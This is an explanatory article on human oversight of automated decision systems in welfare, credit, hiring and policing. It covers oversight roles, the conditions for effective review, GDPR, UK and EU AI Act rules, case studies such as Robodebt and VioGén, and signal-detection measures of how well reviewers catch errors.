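# Human oversight in assessing and improving the outcomes of automated decision systems

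## Automated decision systems and the people who check them

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly influences, decisions about people or cases. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, welfare agencies to find doubtful claims, hospitals to read scans, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring such a system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, similarly defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to step in. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require oversight, and human-centred machine learning, the practice of designing systems around the people who use them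 and the people they affect, is meant to make it workable.

What people can achieve when they oversee an automated decision system depends on their role in the process. A reviewer checks individual outputs and can change them, while a manager may decide how many people the system flags without ever opening a case.

### From record to action

The system starts from a record, which for a benefit claim might hold the claimant's age, declared income, rent and household. It uses the record to compute a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that something is wrong with the claim. A threshold turns the score into a category. If the office sets the threshold at 0.7, a claim that scores 0.72 becomes "high risk" and one that scores 0.69 does not, though the two may hardly differ. The office then attaches an action to the category, such as paying, holding the payment or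 sending the claim to a caseworker. According to the EDPS, Poland's public employment services sorted jobseekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019, using data such as age, education and work history, and the category determined how much support a person received.

Analysts can test a score against the facts, but setting the threshold and choosing the action require a judgment about whom to burden and how much. For example, Suade Labs, which sells regulatory software to banks, normally tuned its model to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases, but had people adjust the tuning for users who wanted the reverse, according to PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance from Singapore's data protection commission.

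The score may come from rules that people wrote or from a model that software fitted to past cases. Some rule-based systems hardly need a score. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax-office income data with what welfare recipients had reported, and a discrepancy often led to a debt notice. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a learned model for advances, the early payments that new claimants of Universal Credit can request. It learned from historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. A checker can read a written rule and point to the line that is wrong, but a learned model may be too complicated to read, and it can reproduce the habits of the staff who made the earlier referrals.

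The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* distinguishes automated decision systems from other programs that apply rules to people by whether the task involves judgement. The Canadian rules exclude a program that enforces a legal minimum age of 18, because applying that limit never required judgement, but they cover a program that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the machine defined.

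### Full automation and decision support

Under full automation, the output takes effect without anyone's approval. The PDPC reports that Grab, a ride-hailing company, left people out of trip allocation because it concluded that they could not review the more than 5,000 trips it allocates each minute and that a poor match did little harm. In decision support, the system recommends and a person formally decides.

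The line between systems that decide alone and systems that advise an official is less clear than it looks. An official who accepts an output mainly because a computer produced it adds little beyond a signature. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as fully automated. The Canadian rules cover both kinds of system, including those that only show an officer a score or summary while the officer decides.

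*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) usefully splits the decision process into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and attaches a different question to each. Is the prediction accurate and fair? Does the recommendation rest on permissible grounds? Did the person who adopted it use judgement, or act by reflex? Did whoever carried it out have the authority to do so, and can anyone undo it?

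These distinctions matter in British welfare practice. In October 2026 the DWP told Parliament in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". But it has used the advances model to flag potentially fraudulent claims since May 2022, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending. In November 2026 IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of another model, which picks Universal Credit claims for review while staff make all the decisions. The three statements are compatible, presumably because a caseworker checks a flagged claim before any investigation. Still, choosing whom to review is itself a decision that affects the claimant, who has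 to answer questions and may be paid late. The department's own fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, takes into account the timeliness of payment for the requests that the model refers.

### A benefits office with 10,000 claims

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are ineligible. Its system flags 1,000 claims for review, including 400 that are ineligible and 600 that are eligible.

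| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Eligible | 600 | 8,900 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A false positive is an eligible claim that the system flags; there are 600. A false negative is an ineligible claim that it misses; there are 100. Accuracy is the share of all claims that the system classifies correctly:

(400 + 8,900) / 10,000 = 93%.

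Precision is the share of flagged claims that are truly ineligible:

400 / 1,000 = 40%.

Accuracy is a poor guide here. A program that flagged nobody would be right about all 9,500 eligible claims and so reach 95% accuracy, two points higher than the real system, without finding a single ineligible claim. Precision also needs to be compared with a baseline. Staff who picked 1,000 claims at random would expect to find 50 ineligible ones, and the system finds eight times as many. No system that flags 1,000 claims could do much better on this measure, because there are only 500 ineligible claims to find and precision therefore cannot exceed 50%.

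The error rate also depends on which group of claims is used to calculate it. The same 600 errors are 60% of the flagged claims but only 6.3% of the eligible ones (600 out of 9,500), so an agency that quotes the smaller figure and a campaigner who quotes the larger one may both be correct.

Real figures can be worse than the invented ones. Over three years, two-thirds of the housing benefit claims that a DWP system flagged as potentially high risk were legitimate, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), so the system's precision was about a third. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that precision was twice as high in the pilot, where two in three of the high-risk cases that staff reviewed were receiving the wrong amount. It puts the cost of the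 needless checks at about £4.4 million.

Agencies sometimes publish the number of cases caught instead. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the DWP's top official told MPs the advances model had identified around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years that an agent then rejected, saving less than £5 million. If the agents were right, that number corresponds to the 400 in the table. It doesn't show the model's precision or how many cases it missed.

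A real office cannot fill in the table because it learns the truth only about claims that somebody investigates. The 100 misses remain unexamined among 9,000 claims that look fine.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight usually describe a person's position in relation to a "loop". The image comes from control engineering, where a sensor measures the state of a machine, a controller acts on the measurement, and the sensor detects the effect. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the image to an early drawing in which engineers extended such a circuit to pass through a human operator. The paper objects that decision systems have no such circuit. They take information from many places and do not routinely receive information about outcomes. For example, an official who refuses a claim may never learn what happened to the claimant.

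These terms are still in use. A person in the loop approves each case. A person on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets goals, such as how many claims to flag and what precision to accept, reviews the overall results, and decides whether to keep the system.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test for the first two positions, based on whether decisions would still be made without the person. If not, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop; otherwise, the person is a "switch", able to redirect the process but not needed to run it. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, even if it has become routine, while a period in which someone may veto the output is a switch.

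When the caseworker in the benefits office falls ill, a sign-off rule leaves 1,000 flagged claims waiting for review. If the system instead stops payment after two days unless the caseworker objects, all 1,000 claimants lose their payments, including 600 who were entitled to them.

"Over the loop" has a less settled meaning. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) separates caseworkers, who decide individual cases, from the politicians and regulators who set longer-term goals, and argues that caseworkers can be caught between the two levels, unable to satisfy both. Baum and Laux would count much of this strategic work as on the loop at a distance, done either afterwards through periodic review or beforehand through limits on what the system may do. The Singapore framework uses "over" and "on" as synonyms. The EU's expert group on AI, in definitions reproduced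 in *Human Agency and Oversight*, preferred "human-in-command" for the power to oversee a system's overall activity and decide when to use it. The group also said that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) stresses that these are roles, and that one person can fill several. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, people in the loop start to rubber-stamp decisions when the queue is long, people on the loop lose vigilance or tire of alerts, and people over the loop are late to notice harm to individuals.

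### Four points at which people can act

People can check an automated decision system before deployment, when they review each case or the aggregate results, and after a complaint. They can catch different errors at each point.

Before deployment, the office decides whether to use a system, what data to give it and where to set the threshold. A change at this stage affects all 10,000 claims, but it is based on forecasts, which the housing benefit pilot suggests can be wrong.

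Once the system is running, people can check individual cases. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, since a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. A caseworker who judges all 1,000 flagged claims correctly will clear the 600 eligible claimants but find none of the 100 missed claims, which are among the 9,000 that nobody opens. Case checks are also easy to drop when staff are short. HMRC, the British tax authority, wrongly stopped child benefit for 23,000 families based on data that falsely showed they had emigrated. It had removed a check against PAYE (payroll tax) records because it lacked experienced staff, according to a National Audit Office inquiry covered in Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact*.

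To find the ineligible claims the model missed, someone has to look at results in bulk. If the office investigates a random 900 of the 9,000 unflagged claims, it should find about 10 ineligible ones, and multiplying by ten gives an estimate of the total. The estimate is rough because a sample could easily contain 6 or 14 by chance. Bulk results also show patterns that no single file contains. UKAuthority reports that the National Audit Office found some evidence of bias in the advances model concerning older claimants. A caseworker who sees one claimant at a time would have had little chance of spotting it. The EDPS notes that sampling happens after the fact, so the harm may already have happened, and people outside the sample get no correction.

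A complaint can bring in facts that neither the system nor the reviewer had, such as that a payslip was misread or a partner had moved out. Complaints can also reveal false positives, because eligible claimants whose payments stop have good reason to object. But the 100 ineligible claimants whose payments continue have no reason to object, so an office that judged its system by complaints alone would miss these false negatives.

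### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and flight decks, where engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working. She called this "an impossible task". A computer applies its rules faster than a person can, and to more variables, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable the operator's judgement of the result is. Bainbridge added that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Her argument applies most directly to a caseworker who sees only the record that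 the system has already scored. A caseworker who can telephone the claimant or ask for a tenancy agreement is better placed, because that check draws on information the system never had.

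## What separates effective oversight from a formality

A caseworker who telephones a claimant may learn that the system has misread a payslip, but the claimant gains nothing unless the caseworker can then release the payment. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They propose four conditions:

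- Causal power: the person's actions can change the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests.

### Removing one condition at a time

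Suppose the benefits office has held a woman's payment because its software counted one payslip twice and doubled her recorded income. A caseworker who meets all four conditions opens the file, sees the duplicate and releases the money.

Without causal power, the caseworker can see the duplicate, but the payment software discards her correction. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option" and compare it to a stop button that does not work. How much power a person needs depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may need only the freedom to disregard the software's ranking and report the fault. The EDPS gives a real example. In 2020, Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The external advisory group Ofqual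 had set up had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

If the caseworker lacks epistemic access, she can still release any payment, but she sees only a score of 0.72, which gives her no reason to release this payment rather than another. She doesn't need complete knowledge, and here the payslip would help her more than an explanation of how the model works.

The name "self-control" is slightly misleading, since it covers much more than willpower. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. A caseworker near the end of a long shift may also look at both copies of the payslip without taking them in. Since she already has the information, the power and good intentions, shorter shifts would probably help her more than a better screen.

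The caseworker may also notice the duplicate and be able to correct it, but not want to. Her manager may judge her by how many cases she closes, or the office may require a written report for every override but none for an acceptance. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to explain their decisions can make reviewers more attentive, but can also discourage them from overriding. They describe a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper.

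Good intentions are less obviously necessary. A caseworker who earns a bonus for each error she finds may care only about the money and still release the right payments. But she would presumably stop looking for errors when the bonus ended, and ignore any that didn't earn her one. Good intentions therefore make more sense as a requirement for reliable oversight than for any single correct decision.

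On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an office cannot fairly blame a reviewer it gave no information or no power. Sterz and colleagues warn, however, against inferring legal liability from their definition. They also do not say how much power or knowledge a given job requires. The list is therefore more useful for finding a defect in oversight than for certifying that a reviewer is good enough.

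### Oversight across an organisation

The four conditions describe an individual overseer, while *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Susanne Gaube, Markus Langer, Tim Miller and colleagues, also considers the organisation that person works in. The paper adds two things to the EDPS's definition of oversight. The first is a goal, to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and the second is a set of grounds for intervening, which can be professional judgement, set criteria or the law. Oversight must also be deliberate, which means that somebody has assigned and trained the people who do it. The paper considers oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

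Sterz and colleagues look at whether the overseer meets the four conditions, while Gaube and colleagues look at what happens to people. A caseworker can meet all four conditions and still prevent no harm if the system never errs. An organisation can check the conditions before it switches a system on, but it can measure harm only once the system is running, and only if it has something to compare the results with.

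The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In its hospital example, the task is to find bleeding in a CT scan of the head. The task layer contains the AI tool that highlights suspect regions, the radiologist who makes the diagnosis, and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for changes in the tool's accuracy, and the software that keeps the records. Using the tool does not count as overseeing it, though the same doctor may do both jobs.

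Oversight takes place on at least three levels. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a developer tracks results across many patients and retrains the model when its performance declines. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by using patients' reports to order retraining.

People at every level go through the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening, and monitoring the effect. Suppose the radiologist notices that the tool has missed a bleed, judges that the patient is in danger, and overrides the tool by changing the report. This corrects only one report, but if she also passes the case on, the safety officer can check whether the tool has missed similar bleeds, and the hospital's governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. Otherwise,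 the tool may make the same mistake on the next patient, whose doctor may be less alert.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* also sets out three grades of success, each harder to reach than the one before:

| Grade | What the person achieves | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits | Decides a claim whose tenancy agreement the software cannot read |
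| Error detection | Finds wrong outputs and decides whether to override them | Spots the duplicated payslip behind a confident score |
| Synergy | Overrides wrong outputs and accepts right ones, so that the pair does better than either alone | Releases wrongly held payments without also releasing many ineligible ones |

Even handover requires a way for the system to pass a case to a person. The EDPS warns that without one, a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on. Synergy is the hardest level to reach because the reviewer's own mistakes count against the result.

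A template based on the framework was filled in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing out the roles showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps in an oversight plan, but the exercise did not measure whether organisations that use it cause less harm.

### The GDPR and the courts

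Lawmakers had to decide when a decision involving a person still counts as automated. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in effect prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) lists three exceptions: a contract, the person's explicit consent, or a law that authorises the decision. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the affected person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

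An organisation that has a person review a decision before it is made escapes Article 22. It may also conclude that it no longer has to tell people about the automation, which makes it hard for them to find out whether the reviewer does anything. Levitina calls the wider danger "compliance washing". European regulators tried to close this loophole in 2017 with guidelines under which a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider information besides the system's output. These tests correspond roughly to causal power and epistemic access. Levitina objects that the GDPR sets no standards for the quality of reviewers.

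The Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sold the score to lenders. When one lender then refused a loan, SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could say it did not know how the score was calculated. The legally relevant decision may therefore come well before an official signs anything. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) counts the ruling among the landmark cases that link human intervention to fairness.

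Dutch courts have had to judge how much human reviewers actually contributed to decisions. Drivers sued Uber after it dismissed them for suspected fraud. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account that its staff investigated such cases before acting, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed because Uber had not shown that the staff's part was much more than symbolic. In a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the district court found that software had cut drivers' earnings for trips it classed as invalid, with no human involvement. The Uber dismissals are a harder and more instructive case because employees did take part, and the outcome depended on what the company could prove about their work.

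### The British rules since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive regime with safeguards. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal review for London's councils, explains that human review still has two functions. It determines whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also a duty in its own right under data protection law.

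In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, explains what makes human involvement "meaningful". The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, and should have the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and should take the relevant facts into account. These conditions apply to every decision. People who design the system or only enter data do not count as involved.

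Occasional spot checks do not count either, because some decisions are never checked, though a random sample may be useful for estimating what the system misses. The ICO also lists approving a benefit, not only refusing one, among decisions with legal effect. If software pays the 9,000 unflagged claims without anyone looking at them, those are presumably solely automated decisions too.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes "human involvement" while a decision is being made from "human intervention", a review that an affected person requests afterwards. An organisation that offers only human intervention is still making solely automated decisions and must provide the safeguards that go with them.

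Employers often misjudge whether their hiring decisions are solely automated. Most of those examined for the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their recruitment software only supported decisions, since hiring managers looked at a dashboard and selected candidates by hand, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each. A single hiring round can therefore include both decisions that legally count as solely automated and decisions that don't.

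The Secretary of State can also specify in regulations which arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) provides this power for law enforcement, and the parallel rules for other organisations do the same.

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a person in the loop is not enough for oversight. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have. The committee also found the wider legal landscape "patchy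 and confused" and asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Unlike the GDPR's test, which applies to decisions, Article 14 of the AI Act applies to the design of systems. It requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept an output without enough checking) and, where appropriate, disregard or override the system's output or stop the system.

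This comes closer to the four conditions than Article 22 does, but Corrêa and colleagues find gaps. The Act splits duties between the provider, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it, but has no provisions on how the deployer should organise oversight or how long oversight should last. A provider could therefore supply a working override button to a deployer that gives its staff thirty seconds per case. The Act does require overseers to have competence, training and authority, as Levitina notes, but people who have all three can still be tired or rushed.

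None of this binds high-risk systems yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. Lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to tie the dates to the completion of technical standards, Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports, so the duties will begin even if the standards are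 not ready.

### Robodebt and the limits of case review

The Australian Robodebt scheme is a hard case because its main fault was a rule. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. He correctly reports no income while claiming. Averaging gives him A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the software flags under-reported income in 13 fortnights and calculates a debt.

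Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated such discrepancies themselves and could get wage details from employers. Under Robodebt, the government left it to recipients to disprove the figure, often with payslips several years old. This removed epistemic access, one of the four conditions, because the government no longer collected the one document that would have revealed the error.

Having a reviewer check every notice would have solved the problem only if the reviewer had fortnightly payslips and could reject the average. Even careful reviewers would have confirmed the false debts if their instructions were to apply the averaging rule. Someone had to withdraw the rule, which is a task for systemic or compliance oversight. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income alone was unlawful.

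Robodebt is also hard to classify under the legal definitions. Its software probably did make decisions, because it estimated what each person had earned and assigned a debt based on the estimate, which is an evaluation with legal effect. But the ICO says that software makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Averaging was a simple rule that officials had set, so under today's British law an agency might argue that its software decided nothing. An agency with a crude formula could make that argument more easily than one with a sophisticated model.

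### Poland, VioGén and the agreement rate

Critics often point to how rarely human reviewers disagree with automated systems. Counsellors in Poland's employment offices could change the category that software had assigned to a jobseeker. They did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Researchers attributed this to the counsellors' lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against parts of the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned it the next year.

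Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner or ex-partner will suffer further violence. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software assigns a risk level, and the level determines how much protection she gets. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases.

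Such figures alone do not prove rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who checks every file and finds the system right every time will also agree with it every time. The EDPS comes close to treating agreement as proof when it calls another police tool, HART in the English city of Durham, a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed its recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records that British and European regulators had advised reviewers not to "routinely" apply a system's recommendation.

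The arithmetic shows what the rate leaves out. Let *q* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and *f* the share of right outputs that they override. Then

agreement rate = 1 − [*q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *f*].

One observed number cannot determine three unknown ones. Here are three invented offices, each with 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a right output creates a new error:

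| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Agreement rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers, good system | 50 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Careless reviewers, poor system | 200 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 150 |
| Reviewers who override at random | 200 | 10 | 40 | 95% | 230 |

All three offices report the same 95%, but reviewers remove every error in the first and miss three out of four in the second. In the third, they leave 30 more errors than the system would have made alone.

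The override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected, which is useful once the system's accuracy has been measured independently. Of the 1,000 claims that the benefits office flags, 600 are eligible. If its caseworkers agreed with 95% of the flags, they would have cleared at most 50 of those 600 claimants, and at least 550 would still be wrongly kept waiting. That would be enough to conclude that the review had failed. By the same reasoning, the Polish counsellors corrected at most about six profiles per thousand. It seems very likely that such a coarse sorting of jobseekers was wrong at least that often, but the override rate alone does not show this. The researchers' findings on time and fear carry more weight, because they identify which conditions were missing.

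VioGén is harder to judge. The officer's answers produce the score, so the officer's judgment and the score are not independent and would be expected to agree often. An officer who senses danger may already have answered the questions accordingly. Under the ICO's criteria, which do not govern Spanish police, filling in the form would not count as involvement, but the power to raise the level might. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. They can therefore correct the worst error, which is to leave a woman in danger with too little protection, but not a level that is too high, even when it ties up protection that another woman needs. Later violence is also an imperfect check on the score, since the protection that follows a high score may prevent the attack that would have proved it right.

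An office gets better evidence by measuring separately how reviewers treat correct and incorrect outputs. It can add files with known errors to the queue and count how many its caseworkers catch, along with how many correct outputs they overturn. It can log whether a reviewer opened the file, which would have distinguished the red candidates from the green ones in the ICO's case study. It can also ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the score, which Sterz and colleagues discuss as a way to keep the output from influencing that judgement. If a caseworker thinks a claim is sound, then sees a score of 0.72 and changes her mind without opening another document, this suggests that the score swayed her, which an agreement rate would not show.

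## How reviewers miss errors and add their own

An office that plants files with known errors in its queue can measure what share of wrong outputs and what share of right outputs each reviewer overturns. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on faint or noisy evidence, converts these shares into measures of how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones and how readily she overturns outputs in general. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the theory as a framework for human oversight. The theory distinguishes a reviewer who does not see an error from one who suspects it but lets it pass.

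### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The signal a reviewer must detect is a wrong output. Overturning a wrong output is a hit, and overturning a right one is a false alarm. In the benefits office, a false alarm occurs when the caseworker clears an ineligible claim that the system correctly flagged. The caseworker makes this error, whereas the system made the 600 false positives counted earlier.

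Each file gives the caseworker some impression that the flag is wrong. The impression is stronger on average when the flag really is wrong, but it varies, and some right flags look more doubtful than some wrong ones. She overturns a flag when the impression exceeds her threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

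The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(31%) is about −0.5. A caseworker who overturns 69% of wrong flags and 31% of right ones therefore has a d′ of about 1. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would overturn equal shares of both and have a d′ of 0.

A bolder colleague might overturn 84% of wrong flags and 50% of right ones, while a more cautious colleague might overturn 50% of wrong flags and 16% of right ones. All three have a d′ of about 1 and differ only in their thresholds. A manager who looked only at hit rates would wrongly conclude that the bolder colleague was best at spotting errors.

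Small tests can distort these estimates. If the office plants five errors and the caseworker catches all five, her hit rate is 100% and d′ becomes infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to work tests where candidates check AI output. It uses a standard correction that adds half a hit and one planted error, which would make the caseworker's hit rate 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. It also recommends estimating sensitivity across several tests.

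To count the errors a reviewer catches, someone must first decide which outputs are wrong. This is easy for a duplicated payslip, but Langer and colleagues point out that identifying unfair outputs requires choosing a standard of fairness, and a reviewer who scores well by one standard may score badly by another.

### The same reviewer with a better system

Suppose the office replaces its system, which flags 1,000 claims and is wrong about 600, with one that flags 500 and is wrong about 25. The same caseworker reviews the flags from both, with the same sensitivity and the same threshold:

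| | Old system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wrong flags before review | 600 | 25 |
| Wrong flags she leaves standing | 186 | 8 |
| Right flags she overturns | 124 | 147 |
| Errors after review | 310 | 155 |

She removes nearly half the errors with the old system. With the better one, she catches 17 of the 25 wrong flags but clears 147 ineligible claims, leaving the office with six times as many errors as it would have had without review. Her skill has not changed, but the better system produces 19 right flags for every wrong one, so she has far more chances to overturn a right flag than to correct a wrong one. At this threshold, her review reduces errors only if more than 31% of the flags are wrong.

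She could adapt by demanding stronger evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, which in simplified form is

β = (right flags / wrong flags) × (cost of overturning a right flag / cost of leaving a wrong one).

Here β is a likelihood ratio. The caseworker should overturn a flag only if what she sees in the file is at least β times as likely when the flag is wrong as when it is right. If both mistakes are equally bad, β for the old system is 400/600, or about 0.67. She should then overturn even some flags that the evidence in the file slightly supports, which would reduce the remaining errors from 310 to about 295.

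For the better system, β is 475/25, or 19, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1 rarely sees evidence that strong. If her impressions follow bell curves of equal width, she should overturn fewer than one flag in a thousand. Almost all of the 25 errors would remain, so her review would improve the results very little, though it would not make them worse.

However, a benefits office may reject the assumption that withholding money from an eligible claimant is as bad as paying an ineligible one. Her original threshold, which corresponds to a β of 1, is right for the better system if withholding the money is 19 times as bad. An office might believe this about claimants who face eviction, but it would also have to accept the 147 payments to ineligible claimants.

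The other way to reduce errors is to raise the caseworker's sensitivity. If she telephones claimants and asks for documents, she might reach a d′ of 3, and with the best threshold she could cut the 25 errors to about 11.

Reviewers may well catch a smaller share of errors as systems improve, since the errors that remain are likely to be less obvious. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by psychologists and other researchers, people have difficulty telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially with more advanced systems. The overview gives a hypothetical example of a diagnostic tool that is right about 90% of patients, overseen by doctors who are right about 80%. If the diagnoses are yes-or-no and the tool's mistakes are independent of the doctors', the tool and a doctor disagree about 26% of patients, and the tool is right in about seven out of ten of those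 disagreements. A doctor who overrode the tool whenever she disagreed would lower the accuracy of the final diagnoses from 90% to her own 80%.

### Automation bias

A good reviewer should therefore defer to a system to some extent. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best human decision-maker uses two thresholds, depending on the system's output. In the original benefits office, eligible claims outnumber ineligible ones by 1.5 to 1 among the flagged claims and by 89 to 1 among the unflagged ones. If wrongly refusing a claim is as bad as wrongly approving one, a caseworker should need much stronger evidence to refuse an unflagged claim than a flagged one.

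Deference to a system becomes automation bias when it exceeds what the system's accuracy justifies or replaces checking. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, trace the idea to aviation research by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system although other available information contradicts it. For example, a caseworker might hold a payment as instructed even though a payslip in the file is plainly a duplicate. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The caseworker might pay an unflagged claim without noticing that the file contains two incompatible addresses.

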